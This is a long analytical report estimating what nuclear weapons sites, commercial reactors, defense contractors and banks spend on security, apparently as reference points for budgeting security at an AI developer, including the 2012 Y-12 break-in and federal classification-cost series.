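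The five NNSA sites with large amounts of bomb material (Nevada, Pantex, Y-12, Savannah River and Los Alamos) spend 6.4 percent of their combined budgets on security, compared with 3.2 percent at the other three NNSA sites. But the share varies widely among the five, and Los Alamos, which makes the plutonium cores of warheads, spends a smaller share than Livermore, one of the other three.

Los Alamos spends 55 percent more on security than Livermore, but security is a smaller share of its budget because plutonium production, experiments and construction help make that budget nearly twice as large. Pantex spends somewhat more on security than Los Alamos, from a budget less than a quarter the size. Construction also lowers Y-12's share, which would be 12.9 percent without the $716.5 million it received for a new uranium processing building.

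The fiscal 2027 request gives a rough test of whether security spending rises with a site's output. Nevada's total budget would rise by 63 percent and its security budget by 4 percent, so security's share would fall from 16.7 to 10.7 percent without a cut in security spending. At Los Alamos, the total would rise by 32 percent and security by 3 percent. Pantex would get 15 percent more overall and slightly less for security. Kansas City is the exception, with increases of 37 percent in its total and 31 percent in security, and NNSA is also expanding that site. These are one year's requests, but they fit the idea that security spending depends on a site's perimeter and targets, and rises when the site adds new ones.

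Such a comparison can easily go wrong. Savannah River's line in the weapons budget rose from $9.9 million in fiscal 2025 to $131.1 million in 2026, while the security money that the department's cleanup program budgeted for the site fell from $170.0 million to $70.6 million. Together the two lines rose 12 percent, from $180 million to $202 million, so most of the jump looks like a transfer between accounts. NNSA also holds about $181 million of its security budget at headquarters and in Albuquerque, and dividing that among the sites would raise their shares by about a sixth.

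The most useful comparison for an AI developer may be between Livermore and Berkeley, two large California research laboratories that have big computing programs and now hold little bomb material. Berkeley does open science and spends 0.8 percent on physical security, which is within the Joint Security Commission's estimate of 0.5 to 1 percent for unclassified programs. Livermore spends 3.8 percent. The difference of about three percentage points is a rough estimate of the cost of classified work at a laboratory that no longer has to defend a stock of plutonium, though the comparison is imperfect because Livermore also has explosives and some nuclear material. Laboratory size also affects the percentage. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which also does open science, spends 4.3 percent because even a $106 million laboratory needs a basic guard force.

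### Before and after September 2001

The largest increase on record came between 1982 and 1992, well before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Energy Department's security costs more than tripled in that period, to an estimated $1.2 billion, and doubled after adjusting for inflation. In the early 1980s, Congress and the department worried about terrorist assaults on nuclear sites, and they paid for alarms, sensors and armed officers. By the end of the decade the United States had stopped producing nuclear weapons, but security costs kept growing. At most of the ten sites the department's Office of Inspector General visited, protection cost more than it had during full production.

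The security budget at K-25, the wartime gas separation plant at Oak Ridge, doubled from $4 million in 1985, when the plant was still producing, to $8 million when the auditors visited in the early 1990s, years after production had ended. Most of the uranium left there was low-grade and spread thinly inside hundreds of miles of pipe. The auditors doubted that anyone would try to steal it, and security officials thought that removing four pieces of equipment could save about $5 million a year. At Savannah River, managers had spent $20 million of a planned $71 million on new perimeter alarms for two facilities. One had already shut down, and the other was due to close before the alarms were ready.

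Some of the spending was wasteful. Armed officers at several sites worked twelve-hour shifts under union contracts that paid overtime after eight hours, and overtime made up between 16 and 56 percent of gross wages. A few officers at one site earned more than $93,000 a year, about $70,000 of it in overtime. Livermore and a neighboring Sandia laboratory had separate guard forces on opposite sides of a street. But the auditors identified savings from better working practices of only about $14 million a year at the ten sites, compared with the $417 million the department spent on its guards. Most of the cost came from the threats the department required sites to defend against.

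By 1994 the department had started to cut security spending, and it asked Congress for $933 million for fiscal 1995. Officials called this a 17 percent reduction from 1992, but a fall from $1.2 billion would be 22 percent, so the two totals probably include different expenses.

The decline reversed after the attacks of September 2001. The department rewrote its design basis threat in 2003 and revised it in 2004 and 2005 to include larger and better-armed groups, so sites hired more guards and bought heavier weapons. By fiscal 2010 NNSA was spending about $770 million on physical security, or about 12 percent of its $6.4 billion weapons budget. In the sixteen years since, its security budget has risen by about 60 percent, while the weapons budget has more than tripled. The security share has halved because the government is building more, not because the sites have become easier to protect.

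Guards have also become more expensive. In 1992 the department had about 5,600 uniformed officers and spent around $74,000 on each, or roughly $170,000 in today's money. NNSA now has more than 2,200 and spends up to $303,000 on each. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different sets of sites and may include different equipment. Still, they suggest that a project copying the weapons sites should budget several times an officer's salary for each officer.

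### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 site and reached the building that stores much of the country's highly enriched uranium. The oldest, Megan Rice, was an 82-year-old nun. The building had opened two years earlier and had cost about $550 million. The activists painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood, hit a corner of it with a hammer and then waited for the guards.

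NNSA was spending about $700 million a year on physical security at the time, yet guards did not respond properly when the activists set off sensors. Energy Department investigators found that guards had grown used to frequent false alarms and that a camera covering the area had been broken for months. Officers inside the building heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not treat the activists as a threat. One contractor ran the plant and another supplied the guards. Repairs to security equipment had been delayed, and extra patrols were used to compensate.

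In the risk formula, the chance of interrupting the intruders (*I*) had fallen so low that the chance of defeating them (*N*) no longer mattered. Y-12 had plenty of armed officers, who would probably have beaten three unarmed pacifists in a fight, but nobody sent them in time. The activists never got inside the building, so the break-in did not test its walls or the defenses within. It is still strong evidence that a security budget is a poor measure of security, because the site had paid for sensors and officers but failed to keep the two working together.

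Y-12 also lost production time after the break-in, because NNSA halted nuclear operations while managers retrained staff and checked procedures. Security at a software project could fail in a similar way, for example if staff came to ignore a monitoring system that raised hundreds of false alarms a day.

### Commercial reactors

Nuclear power plants mainly guard against attackers who would damage the reactor or its used fuel and release radiation, whereas weapons sites mainly guard against theft of a bomb or its ingredients. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, requires at least ten armed responders on duty at all times, as well as fences, sensors, vehicle barriers, background checks and a cybersecurity program. Since 2005, federal law has also required mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years.

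The commission's rules do not require operators to protect a plant against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or someone else. The government is responsible for defense against states. This exemption matters for comparisons with AI because operators' security spending covers defense against a small, capable armed group, but not against the state attackers that RAND's SL5 is about.

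Guard numbers are better known than costs. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, put the guard force at about 9,000 officers at some 60 sites in the 2010s, or 150 a site. By the earlier arithmetic, keeping ten responders on duty around the clock would take only 42 people. The rest staff gates, searches and alarm stations, supervise, cover leave and training, or serve as responders beyond the minimum. Since a typical plant employs 500 to 800 people, security would make up roughly a fifth to a third of the staff.

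Operators don't publish a standard figure for security spending, so its share of a plant's costs has to be estimated. If a site employs 150 officers and each costs $150,000 a year in pay, benefits, training and equipment, its guard force costs $22.5 million a year. The industry spent an average of about $32 per megawatt-hour to generate electricity in 2023, including fuel and capital spending. At that rate, a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time would cost about $252 million a year, and the guard force would account for about 9 percent of that.

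| Site | Annual generating cost | Guard force | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | $252 million | $22.5 million | 8.9% |
| Two reactors | $505 million | $22.5 million | 4.5% |

Both shares would double if an officer cost $303,000, as at NNSA. A site with two reactors probably needs more guards than a site with one, so its share would be higher than 4.5 percent. The figures leave out cybersecurity and the upkeep of sensors and barriers. A range of 5 to 10 percent of generating cost seems reasonable for the guard force, but it is based on assumed wages and an average headcount, not on any company's accounts.

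Operators have long argued that the rules go too far. They say they have spent more than $2 billion on security since 2001, and that reactors are hardened buildings whose safety systems would give operators hours to prevent a release. They argue that police and federal agents would arrive in that time, but the rules give plants little credit for outside help. Competing gas and wind plants have no comparable guard force. The industry also wants lighter requirements for small new reactors, which contain less radioactive material, because a guard force of fixed size would be a very large expense for a plant with a tenth of the output. The $22.5 million guard force would indeed equal about 90 percent of all other spending at a 100-megawatt plant whose other costs per unit of electricity matched the industry average.

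Critics reply that the mock attacks show why the guards are needed. In the commission's exercises before 2001, the attackers exposed serious weaknesses at close to half of the plants, even though operators knew the date in advance. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has argued for years that the design basis threat is too weak. He and others objected when the commission declined in 2007 to add aircraft attacks to it. An operator also bears only part of the harm from a release of radiation, so it will tend to undervalue security.

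The industry is right that the security cost per unit of electricity is high for small plants, and that nobody has shown how much each additional guard reduces the risk. But cost alone can't determine how many guards a plant needs, as the critics say. The threat description is secret, so outsiders can't check whether ten responders are too many or too few.

The government has sided with the industry for now. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, including revising the security rules to cut unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. He gave it until November 2026 to issue final rules. The guard numbers above come from the older rules, and plants may be able to run with fewer officers under the new ones.

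## What do defense contractors pay for classified and secret programs?

Defense contractors mostly protect information, such as designs, test results and sometimes the fact that a program exists, while weapons sites and reactors spend most of their security money guarding physical things. Much of an AI developer's security work would also be protecting information, so contractors' costs would be a good precedent if anyone had measured them well. The percentages spent on security in individual programs roughly agree, but estimates of the whole industry's spending range from under $1 billion to $13.8 billion a year.

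### The Joint Security Commission's percentages

In *Understanding Security Costs*, the Joint Security Commission gave a range for each kind of program, showing direct security cost as a share of total operating cost.

| Type of program | Direct security cost as a share of operating cost (1994) |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5% to 1% |
| Acknowledged or collateral | 1% to 3% |
| Unacknowledged | 3% to 10% |
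| One SAP manager's estimate | Up to 40% |

If the ranges are right, ordinary classification adds 0.5 to 2 percentage points to a program's costs, and hiding the program's existence adds another 2 to 7.

The Commission called the ranges "verifiable data points", but they don't come from a representative sample. Its staff drew on the voluntary industry surveys and reviewed defense and intelligence budgets. The defense budgets left out SAPs, so the range for unacknowledged programs probably rests on what contractors and program managers told the staff.

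Independent auditors validated some of the survey results, including the cost breakdown. Labor, which covered security managers, guards, couriers and the staff who tracked classified documents, made up 60 to 80 percent of the security costs that contractors billed. Buildings, locks, alarms and safes made up another 10 to 30 percent, and the rest was overhead. Only 10 to 20 percent of contractors with classified work accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the cost.

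The 40 percent figure is much weaker evidence than the ranges above it, because it was one manager's opinion of how high costs could go. *Industrial Security Costs* (San Miguel, 1993) recorded what looks like the same estimate a year earlier. San Miguel, who taught accounting at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the study for a working group whose findings the Commission's staff reviewed. In his version, the manager was estimating both "visible and invisible costs." If the two are the same estimate, the Commission listed a guess at both kinds of cost alongside ranges that covered only the visible ones.

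### Inside the contractors' books

San Miguel visited eight organizations in May and June 1993 and described the accounts of the seven that worked for the Defense Department and the CIA. All had volunteered, and he kept their names confidential. Four of the seven gave him both a security cost and a total operating cost, which are used to calculate the last column.

| Company | Employees | Security staff | Security cost | Operating cost | Share |
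|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site B | 90 | 2 | About $900,000 | $8 million | 11.3% |
| Site C | 1,450 | About 42 | $1.4 million | $168 million | 0.8% |
| Site D | 5,300 | 107 | $4.1 million | $600 million | 0.7% |
| Site E | Not stated | Not stated | $716,000 | $120 million | 0.6% |

The three larger companies spent less than 1 percent, although nearly all their business was with defense and intelligence customers. That is below the Commission's range for collateral programs, mostly because of how the companies recorded their costs. Site E's figure omits its secret programs, and Site C charged the cost of a full-time security administrator directly to its SAP contract.

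Site F, a division with $800 million in sales, did not report its total security spending but had 288 security employees. At Site D's average of about $38,000 per security employee, they would have cost $11 million, or 2 percent of Site F's roughly $550 million in classified business. That is in the middle of the Commission's collateral range.

The smallest company spent by far the highest share on security, as a small reactor with a full guard force would. Only half of Site B's business was with the Defense Department and the CIA, so if that half caused all the security spending, security made up more than 20 percent of that half's costs. The $900,000 was an estimate, because the company had no separate security budget. Site B had also declined to bid on some contracts because their security requirements were too demanding, which is a hidden cost.

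One large contractor gave San Miguel a list of items that it did not count as security, including a $4 million communications center, alarm installation, changes to buildings, part of the cost of escorting visitors, and the wages of people waiting for clearances. It booked its safes as furniture. A manager in a "black" program, contractors' slang for a SAP, identified seven cost categories that contained security spending the company's security manager could not see.

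San Miguel drew a rule of thumb from the visits. Security cost about 1 percent of operating cost in ordinary classified work, a generalization he called subjective. In black programs, it ranged from a low of 6 to 8 percent of contract cost to a high of 14 percent. That range is higher than the Commission's, but the two overlap between 6 and 10 percent.

Some customers also paid for security on other customers' secret programs. Site F spread its security costs over all its contracts until NASA and other civilian customers complained that they were paying for protection they did not need. In 1992 it moved $7.6 million of special security costs into a separate pool for the secret programs, and the overhead rate for everybody else fell by 5 percent. A percentage calculated before such a change would understate the cost of secret programs and overstate the cost of ordinary ones.

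### What special access added to the B-2

Much of the extra cost of a special access program (SAP) came from rules added to those that applied to everyone. In 1993, twelve federal agencies set security standards for industry, and hundreds of special access offices could add their own, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Costs Grow, So Do Efforts to Come In Out of Cold*. The Air Force and the Navy had different rules for insulating walls against eavesdroppers. Some filing cabinets met the intelligence agencies' rules and others the atomic agency's. A contractor with secret programs for several customers could end up building the same protection more than once.

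The B-2 stealth bomber is the best-described case. For years, factories around the country made its parts without disclosing what they were for. Some parts went to sham warehouse addresses around Los Angeles, and trucks carried them at night to Northrop's plant in Pico Rivera. There, long hallways divided the work into small areas, and motorized doors closed in seconds to hide what was behind them.

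Such measures cost more in a factory than in a laboratory. Designers can work on a secret component in one locked room, but aircraft parts have to move from team to team, and every wall or disguised delivery adds a step for each one.

The newspaper reported that heightened security had cost the B-2 program "tens of millions of dollars". The program eventually cost about $45 billion for 21 aircraft. Even $90 million would be 0.2 percent of that, while the Commission's range of 3 to 10 percent would be $1.4 billion to $4.5 billion. The newspaper's figure seems too small to cover a decade of guards, clearances, partitions and duplicate handling, and may include only conspicuous extras such as the special doors. The Commission's range may also be too high for a program this large, because many security costs don't rise in proportion to the budget. The true premium for the B-2 could lie anywhere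 between these two estimates.

The cost of security at Lockheed's Skunk Works, the division that built the U-2 spy plane, is also hard to estimate. The Los Angeles Times described computers in lead-lined vaults and regular checks of executives' phones for bugs, but gave no cost. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy's *Overview* (1997) called the facility a model of successfully protecting aircraft that it developed rapidly.

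The Defense Mapping Agency, which made maps for the military and was not a contractor, provides a cleaner measurement. It estimated what it would save if its source material came with fewer restrictions, and GAO's *Classified Information* (1993), a review by Congress's auditors, reports the preliminary figures. Downgrading compartmented intelligence to ordinary Secret would save $5.5 million. Removing classification entirely would save $6.2 million, so nearly 90 percent of the saving would come from ending the special compartments. The largest item, $4.9 million, was for computer operations, because the agency ran a separate system for the compartmented material. An AI developer that kept its most sensitive work on a separate computing cluster would probably have similar duplication costs.

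Programs also tended to keep paying the premium after they no longer needed special access. Donald Rice, a former Air Force Secretary, told the newspaper that he could put a program under special access on his own authority but had to go to the Defense Department and Congress to take it out. Northrop's former security chief thought many programs stayed in special access too long.

### $13.8 billion or $823 million?

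Defense contractors said they billed the government $13.8 billion for classification expenses in 1989, according to *Cold War End Doesn't Ease Secrecy Trend*, a Washington Post article that the Los Angeles Times carried in 1994. The figure came from a November 1990 report to President George H. W. Bush, and nobody had produced a newer estimate by 1994. The Los Angeles Times also gave it as the annual cost of protecting 12,000 defense plants.

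San Miguel cited the same report to the President but gave a very different number. The government had used an Aerospace Industries Association survey of 14 large companies to estimate that security cost them $0.8 billion in 1989. He added that some observers put the cost for all of industry as high as $4 billion.

If both $0.8 billion and $13.8 billion were correct and counted the same things, the 14 companies would have accounted for less than 6 percent of the industry's security costs. That is very hard to believe, because the ten largest contractors alone received roughly a third of the Pentagon's contract money in those years, and a minority of companies did most of the security spending.

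The $13.8 billion total also looks too large compared with the weapons budget. The Pentagon spent about $119 billion on buying and developing equipment in fiscal 1989, so security would have taken 11.6 percent of it. Even under the generous assumptions that a fifth of the money went to secret programs that spent 10 percent on security, and that the rest went to other classified work that spent 3 percent, the total would be only $5.2 billion.

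Individual contractors' claims also need scrutiny. The aerospace company Grumman reportedly spent 840 employee hours a day on security briefings and billed the government $80 million a year for them. That is 210,000 hours over 250 working days, or about $380 an hour, several times what an aerospace employee's time cost in the early 1990s. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the $80 million covered much more than briefings.

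The $13.8 billion therefore can't be just the sum of security charges on invoices. It may include lost working time or ordinary protection that companies would have bought anyway, or it may rest on a bad extrapolation from a few firms. A visible cost between $1 billion and $5 billion in 1989 would fit the other evidence.

The low figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the government office that monitors the classification system. ISOO put industry's cost at $823 million for 2004. The Federation of American Scientists gave a combined total of $9.91 billion for government and industry in 2007. Subtracting the $8.65 billion that ISOO reported for government leaves $1.26 billion for industry.

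| Estimate | Year | Who it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.8 billion | 1989 | All industry | Contractors' reports of what they billed |
| Up to $4 billion | About 1989 | All industry | Observers' projections |
| $0.8 billion | 1989 | 14 aerospace companies | Trade association survey |
| $2.9 billion | 1995 | All industry | ISOO |
| $823 million | 2004 | All industry | ISOO, from volunteer companies |
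| $1.26 billion | 2007 | All industry | ISOO, by subtraction |

ISOO tried to measure the narrower cost of carrying out the presidential orders on classified information. Its *Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities for 2005* describes the method. The Defense Department and industry estimated a total from a sample of companies that volunteered, from four categories of facility. Industry's figure was not broken down by type of spending, because companies kept their accounts differently from the government.

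ISOO's yearly figures for industry's cost vary more than real spending usually does. The reported cost fell from $2.9 billion in 1995 to $693 million in 1997, then doubled to $1.4 billion in 1998. In 2005 it rose by $696 million, or about 85 percent. The Defense Department could not explain the increase because its data collection method left no room for companies' comments.

The 2004 figure of $823 million is almost certainly too low. Fourteen companies alone had reported about the same amount fifteen years earlier, and inflation would have raised their costs to $1.2 billion by 2004. The 2004 figure is also just 0.6 percent of the roughly $137 billion the Pentagon spent on buying and developing equipment that fiscal year, which is within the range the Commission gave for unclassified programs. The companies that volunteered may have been unusually efficient, and their accounts probably left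 out many of the items San Miguel found missing in 1993.

Neither estimate is a good basis for an AI project's budget. The Commission's ranges are rough, but they fall between the two totals and agree fairly well with what San Miguel found in companies' accounting records.

### The government's own bill, and why the series ended

ISOO also added up what federal agencies spent on classification. The first figures appeared because Representative David Skaggs pressed for them. *Billions Spent on Secrecy* (Hernandez, 1996) reported that agencies spent $2.7 billion in fiscal 1995 and that another $2.9 billion went to reimburse contractors.

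| Fiscal year | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2007 | $8.65 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 2011 | $11.36 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 2016 | $16.89 billion | About $1.3 billion |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | $1.49 billion |

Government spending rose nearly sevenfold in 22 years, or more than fourfold after inflation. Together, the two columns equaled about 2.1 percent of American defense spending in 1995 and 3.3 percent in 2017. These percentages are approximate because the columns include spending by civilian agencies, although the Defense Department accounted for 92 percent of the government's share in 1996.

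The trend in reported costs is distorted because the total has not always covered the same agencies. The CIA kept its costs secret from the start. Other intelligence agencies did the same from 2006, according to FAS, which noted that earlier reports had included their costs without any trouble. By 2016 the total included $2.38 billion for the intelligence agencies, ClearanceJobs reported. Some of the apparent growth after 2010 may come from adding agencies back into the total.

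The last breakdown shows a different mix of spending when an organization protects information rather than nuclear weapons. In ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, the largest category was the protection of classified computer systems, at $6.59 billion, or 36 percent. Physical security took $2.63 billion, or 14 percent, whereas guards alone took 53 percent of the nuclear weapons program's security budget. Background checks and other personnel security cost $2.14 billion. A vaguer category, "security management, oversight, and planning", cost $5.45 billion and accounted for about $1.2 billion of that year's $1.5 billion increase in total spending.

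ISOO doubted its own numbers because agencies had trouble separating the cost of protecting secrets from the cost of protecting staff and buildings, and ISOO could not audit or reconstruct what they submitted. GAO's auditors had also struggled to separate these costs about 25 years earlier. The Defense Department spent about $6 billion on security in 1991, but $3.1 billion of that went to physical security, which protected far more than secrets. Across the whole government, the auditors could tie only about $350 million directly to classified information in 1992.

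The series ended with fiscal 2017. The next report had 12 pages, down from 69, and *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, listed classification costs among the missing statistics. In ISOO's *2018 Report to the President*, director Mark Bradley wrote that he had changed the format after his staff analyzed the agencies' data. He wanted new methods that would produce uniform and accurate numbers, and he expected the work to take several years. ISOO does not appear to have published a government-wide total since.

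### What the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification costs

Newer official figures cover the protection of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings and maintenance data. Contractors hold a great deal of it, and foreign hackers have stolen it for years. Since the end of 2017, Defense Department contracts have required companies that handle such information to meet 110 security requirements on their own networks. Companies mostly vouched for their own compliance, but the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program requires them to prove it.

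The department published the program's main rule in October 2024, with estimates of what each company would spend on assessments. Level 1 covers basic contract information. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and most companies at this level must have an outside assessor inspect them every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to resist the most capable hackers, and government staff carry out the assessments.

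| Requirement | Smaller company | Larger company | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, yearly self-assessment | About $6,000 | About $4,000 | 139,201 |
| Level 2, self-assessment, per three years | About $37,000 | About $49,000 | 4,000 |
| Level 2, outside assessment, per three years | About $105,000 | About $118,000 | 76,598 |
| Level 3, new engineering work | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year | 1,487 |

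An outside assessment would cost a small company about $35,000 a year. That is 0.7 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $5 million, and 0.07 percent for one with $50 million. The department estimated the program's cost to industry at about $4 billion a year, averaged over twenty years. That is roughly $18,000 a year for each company, and the total equals about 0.9 percent of the $445 billion the department committed to contracts in fiscal 2024.

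That $4 billion is another reason to distrust ISOO's figure of $1.49 billion for industry in 2017. It would be strange if checking the protection of unclassified information cost contractors more than twice as much as protecting all their classified information.

Contractors objected that the official estimates left out the largest expense. For Levels 1 and 2, the department counted the cost of preparing for and passing an assessment, but not the new software, equipment and staff that a company might need to meet the requirements. Small firms warned that some suppliers would stop bidding for defense work. Companies also complained that a shortage of approved assessors would raise prices and cause delays.

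The department replied that it had left out the cost of meeting the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements because contractors were already obligated to meet them, so a compliant company would have paid for those protections years before. It did include engineering costs for Level 3, where the requirements are new. It also noted that in 2021, to reduce the burden, it had cut the number of levels from five to three and let more companies assess themselves.

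The department's method is a sound way to estimate what the new rule adds, but it is less convincing as an estimate of what companies will actually spend. The Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors were not consistently applying the required protections, so many of them will face new expenses to meet requirements they already had. A company outside the defense industry that wanted to reach the same standard would have to pay for both the existing requirements and what the new rule adds.

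The department began putting the requirement into new contracts on November 10, 2025. Under its schedule, contracts involving sensitive information will generally require outside assessments from November 10, 2026, and the program will apply in full from November 10, 2028.

Level 3 is the closest match to an AI developer's problem because its requirements assume a skilled and persistent attacker. With the initial engineering cost spread over five years, a smaller company would pay about $1.03 million a year, which is 5 percent of revenue for a firm with $20 million in revenue. A larger company would pay about $8.3 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue for a firm with $1 billion. These figures cover only cybersecurity for unclassified information, not guards, clearances or secure buildings.

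## What do banks spend on cybersecurity?

Large banks spend a little under 1 percent of their revenue on cybersecurity, about the same share as a large contractor would pay to meet the Pentagon's strictest cybersecurity level. Banks are the closest commercial match to an AI developer because most of what they protect is digital. A deposit is an entry in a database, and the bank has to keep that database online so customers can use it.

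Banks also face regulators who inspect their defenses and competitors who move quickly. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, has said the bank lost market share to the payment companies PayPal and Stripe, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* (2026).

Banks are attacked constantly, though nobody counts the attacks well. In January 2024 a JPMorgan executive said the bank saw 45 billion hacking attempts a day, but the bank then explained that the number covered all the activity it monitors, including ordinary logins. The consulting firm KPMG interviewed 200 American bank executives for its *2026 Banking Technology Survey* (2026). About three-quarters had seen more attacks in the past year, and 92 percent had raised their cyber risk budgets, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026).

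### What the surveys report

The largest recent survey covers all industries. IANS, a research firm that advises corporate security chiefs, and the recruiting firm Artico Search surveyed 587 security chiefs between April and August 2025. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) puts average cybersecurity spending at 10.9 percent of IT spending and 0.69 percent of revenue. About 120 of the respondents worked in financial services or financial technology.

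Older surveys cover only finance. The consulting firm Deloitte ran the 2019 and 2020 surveys with the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which financial firms warn each other about attacks. Deloitte reported the results in *Reshaping the cybersecurity landscape* (2020) and published a later survey in *Cybersecurity insights 2023* (2023).

| Survey | Respondents | Share of IT spending | Share of revenue | Per employee |
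|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte 2019 | Financial firms | 10.1% | 0.34% | $2,337 |
| Deloitte 2020 | 53 financial firms | 10.9% | 0.48% | $2,691 |
| Deloitte 2020, banks only | 24 | 9.4% | 0.6% | $2,688 |
| Deloitte 2023 | 61 financial firms | Not reported | 0.54% | Not reported |
| Deloitte 2023, banking and capital markets | About 33 | Not reported | 0.80% | Not reported |
| IANS 2025 | 587 firms, all industries | 10.9% | 0.69% | Not reported |

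Banks appear to spend a larger share of their revenue on cybersecurity than they did in 2019, but the survey figures exaggerate the rise because different firms answered each year. Between 2019 and 2020, cybersecurity fell from an average of 10.1 to 9.4 percent of the banks' IT spending but doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 percent of their revenue. If the same banks had answered both times, their IT spending would have had to roughly double relative to revenue in one year, which is very unlikely.

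The decimals also make the IANS figures look more precise than they are. The 2025 edition puts security's share of IT spending in 2024 at 11.9 percent, and IANS treats the fall to 10.9 percent as the end of a five-year trend. But the previous edition put the 2024 share at 13.2 percent, according to Security Magazine, so the two editions differ by more than the fall. IANS also takes a plain average of the companies' answers, so a firm with $50 million in revenue counts as much as one with $50 billion.

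Deloitte and KPMG sell security advice, so they gain when clients believe their peers are spending more. The people who answer the surveys also have an interest in the results. Only 11 percent of the security chiefs in the IANS survey thought they had enough staff. Their judgment may be right, but surveys of this kind can't show whether the average company spends too little.

### One bank, four denominators

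Bank of America spends about $1 billion a year on cybersecurity and $13 billion on technology as a whole, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of America to Invest $4bn in Digital Transformation*. Its costs were around $70 billion in 2025, according to City AM's *'Trust me': Jamie Dimon to defend JP Morgan's $2bn-a-week bill* (2026). It has more than 213,000 employees, according to *A letter to shareholders from Chair and CEO Brian Moynihan* (2026). Its revenue was roughly $110 billion. Most of these figures come from the bank's executives.

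| Denominator | Amount | The $1 billion budget as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology spending | $13 billion | 7.7% |
| Operating cost | About $70 billion | 1.4% |
| Revenue | About $110 billion | 0.9% |
| Employees | 213,000 | About $4,700 each |

Bank of America spends a smaller share of its technology budget on security than the average company in the IANS survey, but a larger share of its revenue, because it appears to spend more of its revenue on technology. Technology takes about 12 percent of the bank's revenue and security takes 7.7 percent of that, or about 0.9 percent of revenue. At the average surveyed company, security takes about a tenth of IT spending, and IT appears to take only about 6 percent of revenue, so security takes well under 1 percent of revenue.

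Its $4,700 per employee is also far above Deloitte's 2020 average of $2,691, or about $3,400 in 2025 dollars, perhaps because a giant bank has more to defend per employee than a typical financial firm. Clearinghouses, exchanges and payment processors, which run little besides critical systems, spent the most per employee in the 2020 survey, at $4,375, though only seven such firms took part.

The $1 billion figure is only approximate. Moynihan was already saying in 2021 that the bank spent more than $1 billion a year, up from probably $300 million to $400 million when he took over in 2010, according to Retail Banker International's *Bank of America ramps up cybersecurity spending to $1bn a year*. If the budget has stayed flat since 2021, inflation has cut what it buys by about a sixth. More likely, the budget has risen while executives keep repeating a round number.

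Spending rose in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of banks, technology companies and government agencies access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help repair the flaws that Mythos and similar models exposed, adding to the 3,000 people Moynihan said it already had "in that area" (International Business Times, *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws*). If each contractor costs $200,000 a year, the extra work adds $200 million a year, or a fifth of the bank's stated cybersecurity budget.

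Moynihan also told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter, but that sum included work on money-laundering rules, and he didn't give separate figures. He expects the cost to fall because "once you patch, you don't have to patch as much." That is true of the flaws already found, but the next model may find others that need patching.

He did not say whether the 3,000 were the bank's whole cybersecurity staff. If they were, they made up 1.4 percent of its employees. If the bank also spent 39 percent of the budget on staff, the average in the IANS survey, that would come to $130,000 per person, which is plausible.

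JPMorgan discloses less. In *Letter to Shareholders*, its chief operating officer, Piepszak (2026), gave a technology budget of about $19.8 billion for 2026 and a workforce of more than 320,000, but no cybersecurity figure. The last clear figure came in Dimon's April 2019 letter to shareholders, which reported spending of nearly $600 million a year and more than 3,000 cybersecurity staff.

That works out to about $2,300 per employee, close to Deloitte's average for the same year. It also allows a rare check on outside estimates. American Banker's *Financial firms spend up to $3,000 per employee on cybersecurity* had used the top of the survey's range to estimate that JPMorgan spent $750 million, which was a quarter too high.

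Estimating the bank's current budget from averages produces much larger errors. The IANS share of IT spending implies $2.2 billion, Bank of America's share implies $1.5 billion, and Deloitte's 2020 per-employee figure implies less than $0.9 billion.

### What the money buys

People and software account for most of a security budget. In the IANS survey, staff took 39 percent, software 29 percent and outside services 12 percent, with the rest going to projects, hardware, training and a discretionary reserve. In 2020, financial firms spent more than half of their security budgets on watching for signs of attack, protecting networks and devices, and controlling who can log in to what.

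Most of this spending goes to running costs. In Deloitte's 2023 survey, operating expenses exceeded capital spending at 87 percent of the institutions. A bank that stopped paying would lose much of its protection within months, because staff have to keep reading alerts and installing patches. These budgets generally leave out the guards, vaults and armored cars that protect cash, so they cover less than the weapons sites' security totals.

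Some large security costs come from changes in technology. Banks face a multibillion-dollar overhaul as regulators press them to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, according to *Banks Face Multibillion-Dollar Cyber Overhaul* (Quinn, 2026). This encryption is designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break some of the methods banks use now.

### How regulators set the floor

Regulators set minimum security requirements for banks. New York's financial regulator, for example, requires the companies it licenses to test their systems for weaknesses every year and to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Regulation drove more than half of the cybersecurity budget at 46 percent of the firms in Deloitte's 2023 survey.

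Regulators enforce the rules with penalties. In 2020 an American bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million over failures that preceded the theft of data on about 100 million people. Regulators also respond to new threats without waiting for new rules. In 2026 the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to plan their defenses against attackers who use AI, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* (2026).

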